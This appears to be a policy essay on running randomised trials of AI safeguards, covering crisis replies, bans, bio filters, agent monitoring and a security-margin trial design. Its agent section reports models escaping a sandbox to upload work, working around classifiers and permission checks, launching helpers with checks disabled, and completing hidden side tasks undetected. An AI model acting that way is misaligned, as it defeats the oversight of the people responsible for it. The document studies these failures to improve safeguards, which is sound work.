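When someone tells a chatbot that they feel hopeless, the model might give them a crisis line number immediately or ask a question or two first. An immediate referral reaches people in danger sooner, but it may end the conversation for someone who only wanted to talk. If a lab learned which reply worked better, it could adopt that reply the next day.

Testing replies to users in crisis resembles a medical trial more closely than a security trial does, because the user bears most of the risk and could die. Equipoise would therefore limit the trial to replies that clinicians already consider acceptable and that differ only in ways clinicians disagree about. An arm that left out the crisis line would fail this standard. A lab could test added protection, such as sending a randomly chosen half of users a follow-up message the next day.

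The reply one user gets seldom affects another user, but the lab may not learn what happened after the conversation. Someone who stops writing may have found help or come to harm. User ratings would be a poor substitute for knowing the outcome, as OpenAI found when users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The lab could invite adults to join the study while they are well and check on them later, but the people who accept may differ from those most at risk.

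A lab can do much of this work before a live trial. Anthropic tests its models on conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. It also found that safety instructions in the standing prompt on its website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A lab can therefore write several versions of such instructions and have clinicians score the replies each one produces.

### Warnings or bans

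A lab that catches someone breaking its rules has options between doing nothing and closing the account. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool sends a suspicious cybersecurity request to an older, less capable model. If an account is flagged repeatedly, the tool may send all of that account's requests to the older model until the user gets verified or the restriction ends.

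Nobody can tell from this policy alone whether a warning would work as well. Some people break a rule because they don't know it, and a ban can cause a wrongly flagged customer to lose their work. For minor first offences, such as sending spam, a lab could randomly choose which users to warn and which to ban. It would still ban anyone who wrote ransomware or appeared to be planning violence.

It is hard to measure what banned users do next. Suppose a lab warns 1,000 first-time offenders and bans another 1,000. Of the warned users, 200 offend again on the same accounts, while 250 of the banned users open new accounts and offend again. If the lab can't link the new accounts to the banned users, its records will show 200 repeat offenders in the warned group and none in the banned group, even though the bans worked less well.

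The lab could identify some of the new accounts from payment details and devices, but careful offenders would hide both. It might be better to compare a warning with a temporary switch to the weaker model, because people in both groups would have less reason to leave their old accounts. If the lab currently does nothing after a single flag, it could also add protection by warning users at that stage.

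### Biological weapons

A live trial of a looser weapons filter would fail nearly every test. One successful attack could kill people who had never used the model, and a pathogen would spread beyond one group in the trial. The result would probably not change a decision either, because a trial with no attacks couldn't rule out a rare catastrophe.

Researchers can study part of the question without changing the public filter. METR (2026) describes a trial with Active Site in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The models seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks.

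That result applies to models from mid-2025. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a later exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology scenario believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' belief is weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide, but it suggests the earlier trial may already be out of date.

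GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months. It also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they urgently need them. A lab that waited for proof of danger could have a dangerous model and no filter ready.

A lab could, by contrast, vary its safeguards on everyday health questions with little added risk, because explaining a blood test has little to do with building a weapon. When Anthropic stopped blocking many of these questions in August 2026, its tests showed about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. The company made the change for everyone. It could instead have introduced the new filter to randomly chosen groups a week apart and measured how much doctors and patients benefited.

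### Permission limits and monitoring for agents

Agents sometimes get around the limits set for them. OpenAI describes an internal model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, a restricted computing environment, so it could upload its work to the public code site GitHub. Earlier models had given up. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rarely starting helper agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

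A lab could add a second monitor to a random half of its internal projects. If the behavior being monitored occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 470,000 outputs per arm, as with ordinary misuse, and more if the true rate is lower. That is feasible for a company whose staff use agents all day. But Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at completing hidden side tasks without detection, so the lab would have to plant test cases to check what its monitors miss.

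Removing limits is much riskier, as the UK AI Security Institute's test showed. Labs should run most such comparisons in a sealed copy of the environment. One possible exception is varying how often an agent asks for approval. Someone who has to approve a hundred harmless steps may stop reading the requests, so asking less often could be safer.

A lab could test approval requirements on projects with complete backups and no outside connection. One arm would require approval for every change, and the other only for deletions and other risky steps. Both would follow OpenAI's advice to developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to approve, and to block them when no reviewer is available. Neither arm would solve the problem of a harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps, for which OpenAI recommends monitoring the whole sequence.

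### A full trial of the security margin

The best candidate for a first trial is how strictly safeguards treat ordinary security questions. The design below uses invented numbers, which a real lab would replace with its own.

The lab would first use replay and shadow tests to see which answers would get through under a narrower margin. Security experts would check whether any of those answers gave attackers more help than freely available tools do. If so, the lab would redraw the margin before applying it to any users.

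The trial would then compare three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | False refusals under the narrow margin | Harmful answers under the narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| The wide margin mostly blocks honest work | Fall | Stay about the same |
| The wide margin stops attackers who rely on low-risk questions | Fall | Rise by half or more |
| Other safeguards cause most refusals | Stay about the same | Stay about the same |

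The trial includes 3,000 business customers that have used the model for at least six months and don't have vetted access. A lottery puts 1,500 in each arm. New accounts stay on the wide margin, so attackers can't join the trial by signing up.

One arm keeps the wide margin, and the other gets a narrower margin for benign and low-risk requests, such as debugging and scanning publicly accessible systems. Both arms block exploit development, malware and everything else in Anthropic's two more dangerous categories. OpenAI still blocks actions such as deploying malware, even for vetted defenders. Any customer can ask to return to the wide margin but stays in its original arm for the analysis.

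The two main outcomes are false refusals and harmful answers. A false refusal is a conversation in which the filter blocks a legitimate request or sends it to a weaker model. A harmful answer is one that two experts agree would help an attacker more than freely available tools would. The experts don't know which arm of the experiment an answer came from, and they count each conversation once, however many times the user rephrased the request.

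They also count harmful answers from the weaker fallback model. As paddo notes, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that model, so a lab that counted only the main model's answers would overstate the protection from a wide margin.

Suppose each customer holds 1,000 conversations in eight weeks, and false refusals affect 3% of them under the wide margin and 2% under the narrow one. If conversations were independent, about 3,800 per arm would be enough to detect the difference. Conversations from the same customer are alike, so the lab might need 51 times as many, which would take about 195 customers per arm.

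Measuring harmful answers requires a much larger trial. Suppose they occur in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the lab will adopt the narrow margin only if it can rule out an increase of 50% or more. By the usual sample-size formula, each arm then needs about 627,000 independent conversations. Because conversations within the same company are similar, the number needed might double to about 1.25 million per arm.

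The 1,500 customers in each arm would have 1.5 million conversations, with about 150 harmful answers under the wide margin. If harmful answers rose by half, the trial would release about 75 more. Outside experts would have to agree beforehand that this risk was acceptable.

For the first two weeks of the ten-week trial, only 100 customers get the narrow margin. Microsoft recommends this gradual approach for software releases. With so few customers, this stage would reveal a configuration error or a large rise in bad answers, but not a modest one. All 3,000 customers take part for the remaining eight weeks.

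The stopping rule has three parts.

- The narrow arm ends at the first confirmed attack that drew on an answer the wide margin would have blocked.
- Halfway through the eight weeks, it ends if it has produced at least 25 more harmful answers than the wide arm. If the margins are equally safe, this would happen by chance about one time in 13. If the narrow margin raises harmful answers by half, it would happen about three times in four.
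- The narrow setting expires every two weeks unless an outside board renews it. The board can also end the trial at any time.

The lab registers the plan before it starts, announces that a trial is under way and publishes the results whatever they are, except for any working attack methods. It does not reveal which customers are in which arm, but it tells users whenever the filter blocks a request.

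Willison describes a policy in Anthropic's system card under which Fable would, without telling the user, give less effective help with building frontier language models. In June 2026, after researchers protested, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff."

The plan also commits the lab to a decision for each result.

| Result | Decision |
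|---|---|
| False refusals fall by at least a quarter, and the trial rules out a rise of half in harmful answers | Give established business customers the narrow margin in steps, and keep measuring |
| False refusals fall, but the trial can't rule out such a rise | Keep the wide margin, and run a larger trial only if the board agrees |
| Harmful answers clearly rise, or the stopping rule ends the arm | Keep the wide margin, and make vetted access quicker for honest users |
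| Neither outcome changes much | Keep the wide margin, and find out which other safeguard causes the refusals |

A favourable result would apply only to customers like those in the trial. It wouldn't justify a narrow margin for new accounts, which attackers can open whenever they like.

### Has anyone proposed this?

Explicit proposals to randomise a live AI safeguard are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum's summary lists testing methods such as internal safety teams, outside attackers, researcher access and bug bounties, but not different safeguard settings for different users. The biology trial with novices is similar, but it randomised access to AI rather than the strictness of a filter, so it could show what people can do with a model but not how they respond when a safeguard stops them.

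Published objections to such trials are just as scarce, probably because few people have proposed any. The closest is the protest over Anthropic's hidden safeguard, which was about secrecy rather than randomisation.

The case for deliberately varying safeguards therefore rests largely on analogy with fisheries, medicine and ordinary software testing. The analogy is fairly good for false refusals. It is weaker for misuse, because people who want to misuse a model, unlike fish, can look for the version with the weakest safeguards.

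### What lab frameworks allow

Labs also have to follow their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve include safeguards for deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The frameworks usually require a lab to strengthen its safeguards when a model becomes capable enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

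Rules of this kind set a minimum level of protection but don't explain how a lab may loosen a safeguard that exceeds it. The most natural reading is that each arm of a trial has to meet the minimum by itself, even if most customers are in the other arm. An arm with a somewhat narrower margin on low-risk security questions might meet it, but an arm without a biology filter almost certainly would not.

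This only works if the framework makes clear how much protection is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 25% for showing in advance that its safeguards would be sufficient. The framework left that judgement to an internal governance body. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a trial arm with looser safeguards complied with the framework, so before the trial the lab should publish its reasons for thinking it does.

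### Waiting before internal use

A more cautious option is for a lab to leave the safeguards alone and test each new model for a fixed period before anyone, including its own staff, relies on it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argues that internal use can itself pose unacceptable risks and that labs should test for dangerous capabilities earlier.

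Official time limits focus more on release than on internal use. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. R&D World reports that a US order asks developers to give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A lab's staff may still be able to use the model during either period. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the lab also delays development and internal use.

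Anthropic introduced a check before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but it lasted only 24 hours. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in that time.

A longer wait would help reveal some problems. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 30 days of realistic use. A one-day review has about a 3% chance of revealing it, while a review of 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) has about a 61% chance. These figures hold only if testers in a sealed environment use the model as intensively as staff would. A month of short question-and-answer tests might reveal no more than a day of them.

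A waiting period adds protection, so it avoids the main objection to loosening a safeguard. But it causes delay and slows research, including safety research. A lab also can't use it to answer the question in the security trial, because nobody outside the lab encounters the safeguard during the wait.

When the wait ends, the lab could still learn something by giving access to a few randomly chosen teams first and adding more every two weeks, with monitoring in place from the first day. As in the staircase design, the staggered starts would help the lab tell whether the new model caused any rise in unwanted actions, while most of the company did not yet depend on it.
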